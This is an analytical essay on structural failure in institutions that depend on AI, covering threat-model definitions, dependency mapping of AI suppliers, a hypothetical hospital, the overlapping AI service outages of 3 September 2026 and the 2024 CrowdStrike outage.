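# Structural Failure in Institutions That Depend on AI

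## What structural failure means and why threat models often omit it

A threat model is a written account of what could harm a system, how, and how badly. The practice developed in computer security, where harm usually begins with an attacker, and many threat models for AI still start with one. They describe a criminal, a hostile state, or an AI system with harmful goals of its own. When one of these causes harm it intended, that is an intentional failure. A structural failure is harm that arises from the arrangement of institutions, suppliers and incentives, without any human or AI aiming at it. For example, hospitals, banks, courts and government agencies that run services on AI depend on suppliers that have outages, withdraw products and make mistakes, which harms the people who rely on those services.

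A hypothetical benefits office pays rent support to 30,000 households. Two years ago it began using a language model to read claims and draft decisions, and it has since moved most of the clerks who used to read claims to other work. The model's provider gave six months' notice that it would retire the version the office was using. The office switches to the new version on a Monday, and the old one shuts down the next day. On Wednesday a faulty software update takes the new version offline until the weekend. Eleven clerks who still know how to assess claims by hand get through a few hundred of the several thousand due that week, and some tenants miss their rent.

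Nobody in this story wanted a tenant to go without money. The engineer who shipped the update was fixing a bug. The provider's managers retired the old version because few customers used it and it tied up expensive computing. The director of the office moved the clerks because the office had to save money and the model did the work well. Together they produced an AI-dependent institution, one that could not deliver an important service at an acceptable level if its AI systems stopped or went wrong. Its fallback, the arrangement for continuing the service without AI, had shrunk to eleven people.

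### Accidents, misuse and structure

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) is the usual reference for this way of thinking. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into misuse and accidents. Misuse meant people using AI unethically, most clearly out of malice, as when someone fakes a politician's voice. Accidents meant AI systems behaving in ways nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road and crashes. The chain of causes behind a harm is often much longer, but Zwetsloot and Dafoe thought both categories drew attention to the last step, and so to remedies that act on that step alone, such as guidelines for engineers or punishment for culprits.

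Their historical example was the European railway network before the First World War. Interlocking timetables meant that a country had to mobilise fast and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, this helped turn largely defensive decisions into a very large war, though historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. The example still illustrates the kind of cause they had in mind, because the trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. They also compared the problem to an avalanche, where asking why the slope became so steep may be more useful than asking what set the snow moving. They argued that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would leave the level of risk about the same.

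AI can change the situation in which people make decisions. If better data processing lets one state find another's hidden missiles, the second state has a reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. Existing pressures can also change how people build and use AI. Investigations of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 showed that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, though commentators had initially blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an over-sensitive system would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

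The Uber crash looks like an accident but has structural causes, so it is doubtful that "structural" is a third category alongside accidents and misuse. Clarke and Whittlestone (2022), in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, argued that it is primarily a perspective. Looking at a risk structurally means looking for incentives that make people, including competent and well-meaning people, more likely to do things that end in harm. Any risk can be examined this way, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One can still ask how much incentives contribute to a particular risk and how much changing them would help. Incentives can raise the odds of accidents, as they did at Uber, and of misuse, for instance when researchers who need publications release models that other people use to mass-produce misinformation.

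Clarke and Whittlestone allow a writer to define a category of risks in which structural causes matter most, as long as the writer says so and accepts that the category's boundaries will be vague. Structural failure is such a category, so it needs some way of deciding what belongs in it.

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, such as human extinction), Krueger (2023) objected that the word "accident" excuses developers who deploy a technology carelessly. Krueger argued that they should have known better and that some of them almost certainly did, and added in the discussion below the post that "a known side-effect is not an accident." Krueger also thought "misuse" was the wrong word, because almost nobody wants to destroy the world, but most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little of that risk in exchange for a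 large personal benefit.

Several readers defended the word "accident". Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing, whereas "structural" sounds as though no particular person or organisation was at fault. Krueger conceded that this was a good point. Steven Byrnes added that the presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, the American nuclear plant that partly melted down in 1979, assigned plenty of blame. Krueger is right that a harm somebody foresaw differs from one that nobody could have foreseen, but Shah's reply is a fair warning to anyone who writes about structural failure. The term describes how a harm came about, which is a separate matter from whether somebody should have prevented it, and often somebody should have.

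Kilian (2024), in *Beyond Accidents and Misuse*, divides structural risks by what comes first. With antecedent structural causes, existing pressures lead to a dangerous use of AI, as when a company releases an untested model because its rivals are close behind. With antecedent AI system causes, the technology changes the setting, as when ranking algorithms on social media shift what people read and believe. In deleterious feedback loops, each change drives the next. For example, one state's investment in AI alarms another, which then invests too. Kilian acknowledges that these categories are somewhat hard to tell apart, because it can be unclear which change came first.

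The benefits office shows signs of all three classes. Budget pressure led the director to reassign the clerks. The model's good performance changed what counted as a sensible staffing plan. Each year without practice leaves fewer people able to assess a claim by hand, which makes the model harder to give up. Kilian's idea of structural risk is broader than structural failure, though. Most of Kilian's own examples concern arms races, nuclear deterrence and public opinion, and a few require a malicious actor, such as someone who uses AI to design a biological weapon.

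The sociologist Charles Perrow described disasters that follow from a system's design in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the Three Mile Island accident. A system has interactive complexity when its parts affect one another in ways its designers did not plan and its operators cannot easily see. It has tight coupling when each step follows quickly on the last, with little slack and few substitutes, so a fault spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow argued that when both are high, small faults will eventually combine into a serious accident, however careful the staff are. He called such accidents normal because the system's own properties produce them, even if they are rare. The benefits office is tightly coupled but not very complex. Its chain of dependence is easy to trace, but when a link breaks there is no time to fix it before rent is due.

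More recent safety research also focuses on structure, as Perrow did. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which applies lessons from past disasters to AI, distinguishes hazards from losses. A hazard is a condition of the system that can lead to a loss but has not yet done so. By this definition, the office acquired its hazard when the clerks moved to other work, before any outage. The paper prioritizes designs in which the hazard does not exist over controls that try to contain it.

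### Taking the intent out of the story

The definitions give a working test for whether a failure is structural. An analyst writes the failure down as a sequence of events, removes every intention to cause the harm, leaves everything else in place, and asks whether the harm still happens. In the benefits office, the tenants miss their rent even though no one intended that harm, so the failure is structural.

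Suppose instead that a criminal gang had locked the provider's servers and demanded a ransom. This would be an intentional failure, because without the extortion there would be no attack and the tenants would get their money. But the gang did not cause the shortage of clerks, which determined how many tenants suffered. The test classifies scenarios, and the same weakness can appear in scenarios of both kinds. An office that lists the loss of its model only under "cyberattack" overlooks that a faulty update can cause the same loss.

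A lawful sanction is a harder case. Suppose a government orders a provider to stop serving a named trading company, and a small clinic loses its transcription software because the software's maker belongs to the same corporate group. The test should be applied to one harm at a time, removing only the intentions directed at that harm. The trading company's loss is then intentional, because the officials meant to hurt it. The clinic's loss is a structural failure, even though it began with a hostile act against the trading company, because the officials had never heard of the clinic and would have signed the same order if they had wished it well. Removing the intention to hurt the trading company as well would make the clinic's loss look intentional, since there would then be no order and the clinic would keep its software.

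The sanction also shows why it matters to distinguish intending an act from intending its harm. Structural failures involve many deliberate acts. The provider retired its old model on purpose, after holding meetings and publishing a date. A comment under Clarke and Whittlestone's post helps draw the distinction by using a legal scale that runs from intent down to accident. The right-hand column applies this scale to a provider that retires a model.

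| Grade | What it would mean for the provider's managers |
|---|---|
| Intent | They retire the model in order to hurt a customer |
| Oblique intent | They know that some customers' services will stop, and go ahead for other reasons |
| Recklessness | They know that services might stop, and go ahead |
| Negligence | They do not consider the possibility, and should have |
| Accident | Nobody could have expected them to know |

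Only the top row describes intentional failures. Failures in any of the other rows can be part of a structural failure, including those in the second row, where Krueger's known side effect belongs. Which row a failure falls in makes little difference to how long the service is down, but a good deal of difference to what an institution can do beforehand. Managers who know that services will stop can give notice, extend a deadline or answer a complaint, and customers can bargain with them, which they can't do over a failure that neither side has foreseen.

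The test rules out intentional harm, but it doesn't establish that a failure is structural. A clerk who mistypes an account number harms a tenant without meaning to, and the cause need not be structural. As the avalanche comparison suggests, we also need to ask whether the risk would have stayed about the same if that one person had behaved better. A more careful engineer would have prevented Wednesday's outage, but the office would still have had eleven clerks and no older model when the next outage came.

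### What official and company threat models cover

Writers on structural risk have complained for years that it is neglected. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* (2019) described a field focused on harms for which a specific actor is responsible. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026) found that most work still focused on systems that become too powerful, too autonomous or too misaligned with human values, and far less on organisations. They used the *Challenger* space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX to argue that AI developers are prone to the same drift toward failure. A stronger complaint is that analyses of AI catastrophe assume either an adversary or a misaligned agent, but the leading official documents only partly support this.

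The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and a Code of Practice from July 2025 offers a way to meet them. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the Code requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. The first covers accidents as well as attacks. Loss of control concerns a model that people can no longer reliably direct or shut down. Cyber offence and manipulation both involve a person or system acting against a target. The list does not include outages, withdrawn products, or errors that many institutions make at once.

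The Code also requires developers to look for other risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society as a whole. Its examples include major accidents and risks to critical infrastructure, and it lists unreliable performance and the number of business users as possible sources of risk. If a developer learns that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, it normally has two days to report it, whether or not anyone intended the disruption. A developer could analyze structural failure thoroughly under these provisions, but the Code does not require it to start with that analysis.

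Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace much of the narrowness to the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk to be specific to the high-impact capabilities of the most advanced models. On the reading they think prevails, even a severe danger does not count if a less advanced model poses it to roughly the same degree. An outage would presumably not count, since an old model can go offline as easily as a new one. Their own framework begins with a case of this kind. When hundreds of applications depend on one model, the model becomes a single point of failure, a component whose loss stops everything that relies on it.

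They also report that negotiators drawing up the list of four disagreed over whether to concentrate on extreme risks or to give equal weight to harms that are more likely now, such as those to fundamental rights. The wider option would have made developers' costs harder to calculate, and the published text was a compromise. At least one developer has since adopted the same four as the primary categories in its own safety framework, as of the November 2025 version. That framework defines systemic risk as foreseeable large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society, whether or not anyone intends it, so ordinary failure fits the definition but has no category of its own.

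*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence on general-purpose AI with guidance from more than 100 experts and sorts the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malfunctions include unreliability, such as invented facts, flawed code and misleading advice, none of which requires bad intent. The two systemic risks listed concern labour markets and people's ability to make informed choices. Neither is about losing a service, though a chapter on societal resilience describes strengthening critical infrastructure as a way to absorb shocks.

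The 2026 edition concentrates on "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Its stated reasons, which do not concern intent, are that scientific understanding is thinnest there and that other bodies, including a United Nations scientific panel, look at the broader effects. Dependence on a supplier is a familiar problem that weaker models also create, so selecting for emerging risks tends to leave it out. Much the same happened in the AI Act. Both documents select for advanced capability, which people most readily connect with weapons, hacking and loss of control.

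The word "systemic" also causes confusion. Bengio and colleagues use "systemic risk" for risks that result from the widespread deployment of highly capable AI across society, and they note that the EU uses the term for risks of large-scale harm. An older use, from finance, refers to the breakdown of a whole system rather than one of its parts. The sense closest to that, and the most useful for institutions, is the risk that a whole sector or society loses a function, rather than just one institution. The benefits office's bad week is a structural failure but not a systemic one. It could be both if every benefits office in the country used the same model.

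Some threat models do include structural failure. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, lists "Critical System Risks" and "Social Cognition and Structural Risks" among its five areas. It ranks critical system risks among the most pressing present concerns, with real harm already under way. Its definition of an AI incident includes disruption to critical infrastructure caused by the development, use or failure of an AI system, and does not mention motive. However, "Catastrophic and Existential Risks" is a separate area that mainly covers loss of control over highly autonomous systems, deception, self-replication and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Infrastructure failure is treated as a present harm and has no clear place in the account of catastrophe. Of all these documents, this one best supports the complaint that structural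 failure is left out, at least where catastrophe is concerned, but the complaint is too strong as a claim about AI risk analysis in general.

A count of published risks by intent would be useful here, but should be read with some caution. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of risks drawn from earlier documents, classifies entries by the entity responsible, intent and timing. Its compilers could code 1,480 of 1,725 entries, or 86 per cent. Of the rest, 136 had too little information about entity, intent or timing, and 87 did not fit the definition of a risk. A few descriptions were too broad to code, such as "damage to political and economic institutions". A count could understate harm with no single author, because such harm is awkward to describe under those headings. It would also measure how often people have written about a risk, which is a poor guide to how likely or severe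 the risk is.

### Why analysts start with intent

Some of the reasons are psychological or habitual. Kilian thinks that attacks and rogue systems hold the public's attention because they are visceral and unambiguous. *AI Ethics for Systemic Issues* points to short-term thinking in business and politics, which favours obvious benefits over harms that are slow and hard to see. Researchers' standards of proof may also play a part. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) criticises the demand that researchers show a direct link between their work and a specific failure, because it assumes that causation is linear and excludes remote or indirect causes. The benefits office example would fare poorly by this standard, since no single decision in it leads directly to a missed rent payment.

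There are also better reasons for leaving structural failure out of threat models. An adversary looks for the weakest point and changes tactics when a defence works, so past attacks may be a poor guide to the next one. A faulty software update does not target an office because it has just lost its fallback, and analysts can estimate the risk of outages from past ones more readily than they can predict a determined attacker. It is therefore reasonable to use separate methods for the two. Many analysts also believe that the worst intentional harm would exceed the worst accidental harm, but whether they are right depends partly on whether ordinary failures can accumulate into something much larger.

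Threat models also often omit structural failure because of who writes them. A developer's safety framework covers what an individual model could do. The weakness in the benefits office came from the combination of a model, its retirement date and the office's staffing plan, and the developer could see only the first two. It could not know how many clerks could still assess a claim, so writing that part of the threat model was the office's responsibility.

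## Mapping what an institution depends on

An institution can write its part of a threat model only if it knows what its services run on. British regulators already require financial firms to list their important business services, map the resources behind each one and set an impact tolerance, which is the longest or worst disruption the firm has decided it can accept. Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that firms should add AI to that map instead of leaving it to the committees that check models for accuracy and fairness. A model can pass all of those checks even if a service can't run without it. Shelby had banks and similar firms in mind, but a hospital can follow the same steps once it has listed its services.

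### From the service down to the power supply

Mapping starts with a list of services, which should be things that people outside the institution receive. In a hospital, assessing patients who arrive at the emergency department is a service. The data platform is a resource that services use, so it belongs lower on the map. Starting from services limits the work, because nobody needs to trace a component whose loss no patient would notice.

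The next step is to find every AI component in each service. The institution built or bought some of these knowingly, but others came inside purchased software. Shelby notes that vendors and project teams often bring in AI without anyone recording it in the register. A records system may gain a summary button in a routine update, with no new contract for the purchasing department to review, and a survey of department heads will probably miss it. Following one real case from start to finish works better, with the analyst asking staff at each screen what the software fills in for them. The analyst can then check their answers against supplier invoices and logs of the outside services that the institution's computers contact.

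Beneath each component there is a chain of suppliers, which the analyst traces one layer at a time.

| Layer | What to ask for | What often stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Application vendor | The models and versions the product calls, and when the vendor last ran it on a different one | Which model handles a given request, if the vendor switches between several |
| Model provider | Incident history for that model, its retirement date, and the clouds that serve it | The causes of past incidents, and how traffic divides between sites |
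| Cloud host | The region that runs the work, and anything it needs from other regions | Internal systems that several regions share |
| Computing site | The building's owner, operator and other large tenants | Often the building itself |
| Network | The carriers, and the physical routes of their cables | Stretches where two carriers use the same route |
| Power | The grid connection, the backup generators, and the date of their last test under full load | Substations that feed several sites |

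A hospital usually has a contract only with the first of these suppliers, so it has to ask that vendor about the others, and the vendor may not know the answers. Public status pages provide some of this information, but OpenAI's *Elevated errors in ChatGPT conversations for Free and Go plans* includes a note that the company's availability figures combine all customer tiers, models and types of error, so one customer's service could be much worse than the published figure.

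A component can also fail without going offline. Shelby gives the example of a credit model that scores every application on time but makes steadily worse decisions because the firm has started lending to a different kind of customer. This is silent degradation, in which a system's answers get worse while it still appears to be working. It is especially hard to catch when an outside supplier provides the model, because the supplier may change the version without telling the firm. The map should therefore name, for each component, the person who would notice if its answers got worse.

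Some entries will stay blank even after repeated requests. It is safest to mark these "unknown" with the date of the last request, and not to count two suppliers as independent while both are "unknown" at the same layer. This may make a backup look weaker than it is, but a hospital that wrongly assumes its suppliers are independent will discover the mistake during an outage, when the backup fails too.

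### Sorting components by what their loss would do

A finished map can run to hundreds of entries, and Shelby offers a matrix for deciding which of them deserve attention. One axis is criticality, meaning how much the component contributes to an important service and how badly its failure would eat into the impact tolerance. The other is substitutability, how quickly and cheaply the service could continue with another model, another provider or no AI. Shelby divides it into three classes:

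- A component is substitutable if the institution could adopt another model or provider with acceptable effort and in acceptable time.
- It is degradable if the service could fall back on a reduced or non-AI method, such as manual work or a fixed set of rules, and stay within its impact tolerance.
- It is irreducible if there is no workable fallback, so that losing the component means losing the service.

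Criticality is rated high or low, and combining it with how replaceable a component is gives four tiers. Tier 1 holds irreducible components of high criticality. Shelby wants the board to know about each one, and the firm to plan its exit and work on making the component replaceable. Tier 2 holds the other components of high criticality, for which the firm should keep and rehearse a fallback. Tier 3 holds irreducible components of low criticality, where the main danger is that staff gradually start using them for more important work. Tier 4 holds substitutable components of low criticality, which need only ordinary monitoring and change control. Shelby's table has no entry for degradable components of low criticality, though Tier 4 seems the natural place for them.

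A component's tier depends heavily on which non-AI alternatives the institution has kept. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank's customer-service assistant is in Tier 2 because the bank still staffs a contact centre that can take the calls. If the bank cuts the contact centre, the assistant moves towards Tier 1 even though the software hasn't changed. In another example, a firm replaces the fixed rules that check payments for suspicious activity with a machine-learning model. If the firm has scrapped the old rules and has no other non-AI method, the new model is in Tier 1.

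The examples are stylised, and Shelby acknowledges that the classification is qualitative and could be replaced by a measured score for the time and effort a switch would take. Until someone develops such a score, two careful analysts could put the same component in different tiers.

### Three minor tools in one hospital

A hypothetical hospital shows how the matrix works outside finance, and where reading it one component at a time goes wrong. The hospital uses AI in three places. In the emergency department, a tool suggests how urgent a new patient's case is based on their symptoms, and a nurse decides. In the outpatient clinics, another tool drafts notes from the audio of consultations. A third uses the finished notes to assign the codes the hospital needs to bill insurers.

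Each department has rated its own tool as low in criticality and degradable, for sensible reasons. Nurses sorted patients by urgency long before the tool arrived, doctors can type their notes, and bills can wait a few days. The hospital therefore places all three tools in Tier 4 and spends its limited time on other things.

The tools come from three vendors and have different brand names. When the analyst traces each one down a layer, all three call the same provider's model, so an outage there would disable all three at once. The emergency department sees 240 patients a day, and each assessment takes three minutes longer without the tool, adding 12 hours of nursing time. The clinics hold 600 consultations, and typing adds six minutes to each, or 60 hours of doctors' time.

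The hospital might find those hours if only one department needed them. But the emergency department plans to borrow nurses from the clinics, while the clinics plan to have those same nurses type while the doctors talk. The billing office plans to ask doctors to choose the codes themselves, on a day when the doctors already have 60 extra hours of typing. Each plan works on its own, but they fail together because they draw on the same people.

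Shelby's last step deals with this by assessing the provider as well as the components. When one provider supports several services, its combined criticality can exceed that of any single use. This is concentration risk, which arises when many users, or many services of one user, rely on few suppliers. In Shelby's example, one provider supplies a customer-service assistant, some internal office tools and a document reader for new accounts. In the hospital, the provider's criticality is high. It belongs in Tier 2 if the staff could carry out all three plans at once, and otherwise in Tier 1.

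The easiest repair may be to move one of the three tools to another provider. If the note-taking vendor can switch models, the clinics' nurses stay free to help in the emergency department when the first provider fails, as long as the second is still working. A map that lists only the providers' names can't show whether the second would be.

### The outages of 3 September 2026

Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's ChatGPT and SpaceXAI's Grok, three of the best-known AI services, failed at overlapping times on the morning of 3 September 2026. Walker (2026) noted that morning in *Widespread AI outage underway* that outages are common, but that it is unusual for all three services to go down at once.

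The timeline below combines WIRED's reporting with copies of the companies' status updates in Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026), for Claude, and *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026). Times are Pacific.

| Time | Service | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 6:23 | Claude | Anthropic begins reporting errors (6:26 in the copied record) |
| 6:30 | Grok | SpaceXAI reports an outage on all its platforms |
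| 6:41 | Claude | Anthropic reports that it has identified the cause, without naming it |
| 7:43 | ChatGPT | A routing error begins |
| 7:58 | ChatGPT | OpenAI opens a second incident record |
| 8:17 | ChatGPT | OpenAI puts a fix for the routing error in place |
| 8:25 | Claude | Only two models, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, still have problems |
| 9:16 | Claude | The errors end |
| 9:55 | ChatGPT | OpenAI closes the second incident |
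| 10:05 | Grok | SpaceXAI marks the outage as over |

Reports differ on how long ChatGPT was disrupted because OpenAI kept two incident records. IsDown's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) copied the first, which matches the 34-minute routing error. The second lasted almost two hours, and OpenAI closed it without giving a cause. *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* (Ticong, 2026) compared the companies' records and found that all three services were affected together for 93 minutes. That period runs from the start of the routing error to the end of Claude's errors, so it includes both of OpenAI's incidents. If only the routing error is counted, the overlap is 34 minutes.

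It is also hard to tell from the figures how badly the failure affected any one customer. Anthropic and OpenAI both reported "elevated errors", meaning some requests failed, and OpenAI said ChatGPT was unavailable to "some users". A hospital whose software used an unaffected Claude model might have noticed nothing.

Duke IT's *AI* (2026) confirmed a problem with OpenAI's services at 8:11 a.m. Pacific time and added 18 minutes later that Claude was having problems too. By then Claude had been failing for about two hours. Someone who moved their work from ChatGPT to Claude after reading the first notice could have run into the second failure. Duke University listed two of its services as affected, ChatGPT Edu and DukeGPT. Because DukeGPT has the university's name, an inventory organized by product name could easily miss the AI providers it relies on.

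### What the companies stated and what others guessed

The three companies' explanations varied widely in detail. OpenAI attributed the first ChatGPT incident to a routing error. SpaceXAI confirmed an outage at its "Memphis compute center" but did not disclose the cause, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic called its problem an infrastructure issue, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). None blamed another company.

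The rest was inference. Simultaneous outages in one industry usually suggest a shared supplier, such as a cloud company or a content delivery network, which passes web traffic between sites and their users. But WIRED found that Cloudflare, Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure had reported no outages that day. Some users also complained about Google's Gemini, and a few reports counted it as a fourth failure. Google never confirmed an outage, and CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* found no matching event in Google's cloud status history.

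Another guess was that people locked out of Claude and Grok had rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. ITPro's *AI is increasingly becoming operational infrastructure rather than a productivity add on* traced the idea to users on X. The timing fits, since ChatGPT's trouble began more than an hour after the others'. A surge of visitors could expose a routing fault and could also explain the second incident, for which OpenAI gave no cause. No company has published traffic figures that would show whether the surge happened.

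### The lease in Memphis

SpaceXAI apologized that day to Grok's users and to its "impacted compute partners", which it did not name. Anthropic was an obvious candidate because it had agreed in May 2026 to rent computing from SpaceX at two sites, Colossus and Colossus II. According to SpaceX's share prospectus, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, with a lower fee for the first two months, and either company can end the agreement with 90 days' notice. The total is nearly $45 billion (Bloomberg, 2026).

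The agreement gave Anthropic all of the first site, a Memphis data centre with more than 220,000 Nvidia processors, and a growing amount of capacity at the second. According to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*, Anthropic planned to use this capacity mainly to answer requests from Claude's subscribers. A failure there could therefore affect customers within minutes, while a failure at a site used to train new models might not affect them at all.

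A common-cause failure, in which one shared cause makes several components fail at once, is a plausible explanation for the failures of Claude and Grok. Their first notices came seven minutes apart. One company rented computing from the other in the city where the outage happened, for the kind of work that failed. SpaceXAI also acknowledged that the outage had affected at least some of its tenants.

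However, if Anthropic had the whole of the first site, Grok was presumably running elsewhere, so losing that site would not explain both failures. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had struggled to connect the site to its other data centres because of delays and mismatched chips, which suggests that the sites worked fairly separately. A shared cause would then have to lie at the second site, where both companies had computing, or in something that served both sites, such as power or a network link. SpaceXAI did not say in its statement which site had failed.

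Claude's recovery fits either account. Most of its models were back by 8:25, well before Grok recovered. ITPro pointed out that Anthropic also gets computing capacity from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so it could have moved work away from Memphis while SpaceXAI was still making repairs. It could equally have been fixing an unrelated fault of its own.

The case for a shared cause is much weaker for ChatGPT. OpenAI described a fault in its own routing, and there is no public evidence that its services run in Memphis. Perhaps the most likely explanation is that Claude and Grok shared a cause and ChatGPT failed separately, but this remains a guess because the companies behind Claude and Grok have not confirmed it. A coincidence would be less surprising if each service often fails on its own.

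An institution that used Claude, with Grok as its backup, would have listed two model providers on its map and marked Claude as replaceable. Anyone who had read SpaceX's prospectus in May could have added that both providers might rely on the same computing site. Few hospitals read the share prospectuses of their suppliers' suppliers, and a vendor that sells them AI software is better placed to do so.

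### Reading concentration figures

Shelby describes an overall pattern in which a small number of firms supply the most capable models and even fewer supply the infrastructure below them. The figures for each layer are hard to compare because they measure different things.

For models, Shelby cites a survey of British financial firms that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024. About three quarters of the firms used AI, and large general-purpose models accounted for roughly a sixth of the uses. The survey is two years old, which is a long time in this market, and the figures Shelby gives don't show how many of these uses depend on the same provider.

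Anthropic's contracts reveal more about the cloud and site layers. *Anthropic's Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift* (eido-askayo, 2026), a blog post relaying the company's funding announcement, reports that its recent agreements include up to 5 gigawatts of new capacity from Amazon and 5 gigawatts from Google and the chip company Broadcom. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts the company's total computing commitments at about $800 billion. The 220,000 processors at the first Memphis site need roughly 300 megawatts, or 3 per cent of those 10 gigawatts, if each draws about 1.4 kilowatts including cooling and supporting equipment.

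That percentage would be a poor guide to what happened in September, though. Anthropic had contracted for the 10 gigawatts, but much of that capacity may not have been running yet, while the Memphis processors were meant to serve customers immediately. A site with 3 per cent of the planned capacity could easily handle a much larger share of one morning's traffic.

At the chip layer, the first Memphis site runs on Nvidia processors, while the Google and Broadcom agreement is for TPUs, Google's own AI chips. Using both protects Anthropic against a design fault in either kind. If a chip maker stopped shipping tomorrow, the processors it had already delivered would keep working. Dependence on one chip maker therefore mostly threatens the supply of new computing over months and years, and a hospital concerned about service in the coming days can give it low priority.

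Market share gives a rough idea of how many customers one provider's failure would reach, but not of whether two providers would fail together. Economists often measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage share and adding up the results. A market with four model providers at 25 per cent each scores 2,500, while one with a provider at 60 per cent and four at 10 per cent scores 4,000. The higher score suggests more risk. But if the four equal providers all rent the same building and the five unequal ones share nothing, losing the building stops every customer in the first market, while the worst single failure in the second stops 60 per cent of them.

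Market shares also usually measure spending, so a software company that runs a model all day counts for far more than a hospital that sends it a few thousand notes, although the hospital may have much more to lose. A customer that is free to change supplier may also be unable to do so in time. Kahn (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave whenever they like. The hypothetical hospital could cancel all three of its tools this afternoon, but it would still need the clinic nurses in two places at once tomorrow.

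## How cloud outages have spread

The companies whose AI services failed in September 2026 disclosed little about the causes. Cloud companies have been more open about their worst failures. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, promises to publish a report after any problem that affects customers broadly and significantly, and to keep it online for at least five years. A company has reasons to understate its own mistakes in such a report, but only its engineers can see the whole chain of events. Estimates of customers' losses have to come from other sources.

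### CrowdStrike, July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, security software that monitors computers for signs of an attack. On Windows, part of Falcon runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system. A fault there can crash the whole computer, whereas a fault in an ordinary program usually closes only that program.

CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two kinds of update. New versions of the software went first to the company's own staff, then to early adopters, then to everyone else, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Content updates, which told the software what new kinds of suspicious behaviour to look for, skipped those stages and went to all customers at once because they were meant to keep up with attackers.

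CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February 2024, when the company added a new type of detection. Its definition listed 21 fields, but the code behind it supplied only 20 values. In every automated test, engineers had filled the 21st field with a wildcard, which means "match anything", so the software never had to look for the missing value. A stress test in March passed, and four live updates that spring caused no trouble because they used the same wildcard.

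At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released an update that required a specific match in the 21st field. The program that checks updates before release had approved it because it relied on a faulty definition that listed 21 fields. On customers' computers, Falcon had a list of only 20 values, so it read past the end of the list and crashed Windows.

CrowdStrike withdrew the update 78 minutes later. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update had reached 8.5 million computers, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Computers that had already crashed could not stay running long enough to download a correction. According to GeekWire, someone had to start each one in safe mode, a stripped-down version of Windows, and delete the faulty file. By 29 July, the number of Windows computers in contact with CrowdStrike was back to about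 99 per cent of its earlier level, which is within normal weekly variation.

### What hospitals, banks and airlines lost

The best evidence on hospitals comes from *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers happened to be scanning American hospitals' public internet addresses already, looking for signs of ransomware. On 19 July they detected disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34 per cent. They then classified the 1,098 affected services, largely by hand. Of these, 239 were directly related to patient care, including fetal monitoring, medical images and the portals that staff use to read records. More than half had no clear relevance to care or could not be identified. Most of the hospital services they timed were back within six hours, but about 8 per cent took more than two days.

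These scans detect disruption only from the outside, so a hospital whose public address stopped responding may still have had its records available internally. The study also had no data on harm to patients. Still, the timing suggests a link to the outage. Connections that health organisations use to share records failed about six times a day in the two weeks before the outage and 128 times on the day itself.

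The most widely quoted financial figure for the CrowdStrike outage comes from *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) by Parametrix, which sells insurance against technology outages. Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion. By its count, the outage disrupted about a quarter of them. The figure covers lost revenue and extra expenses, according to the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. Parametrix produced it within five days, using a financial model based on its monitoring of technology companies and its records of past cloud failures rather than adding up losses that companies had reported. The figure excludes knock-on losses at other businesses.

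In its press release, Parametrix (2024) estimated that healthcare companies lost the most from the CrowdStrike outage, $1.94 billion, followed by banks at $1.15 billion. Axios' *Fortune 500 lost an estimated $5.4B in CrowdStrike outage* (2024) reported that the outage affected roughly three quarters of the top healthcare organisations and banks, and every airline in the Fortune 500. Less than 1 per cent of Windows machines failed, but they were concentrated in organisations that buy this kind of security software.

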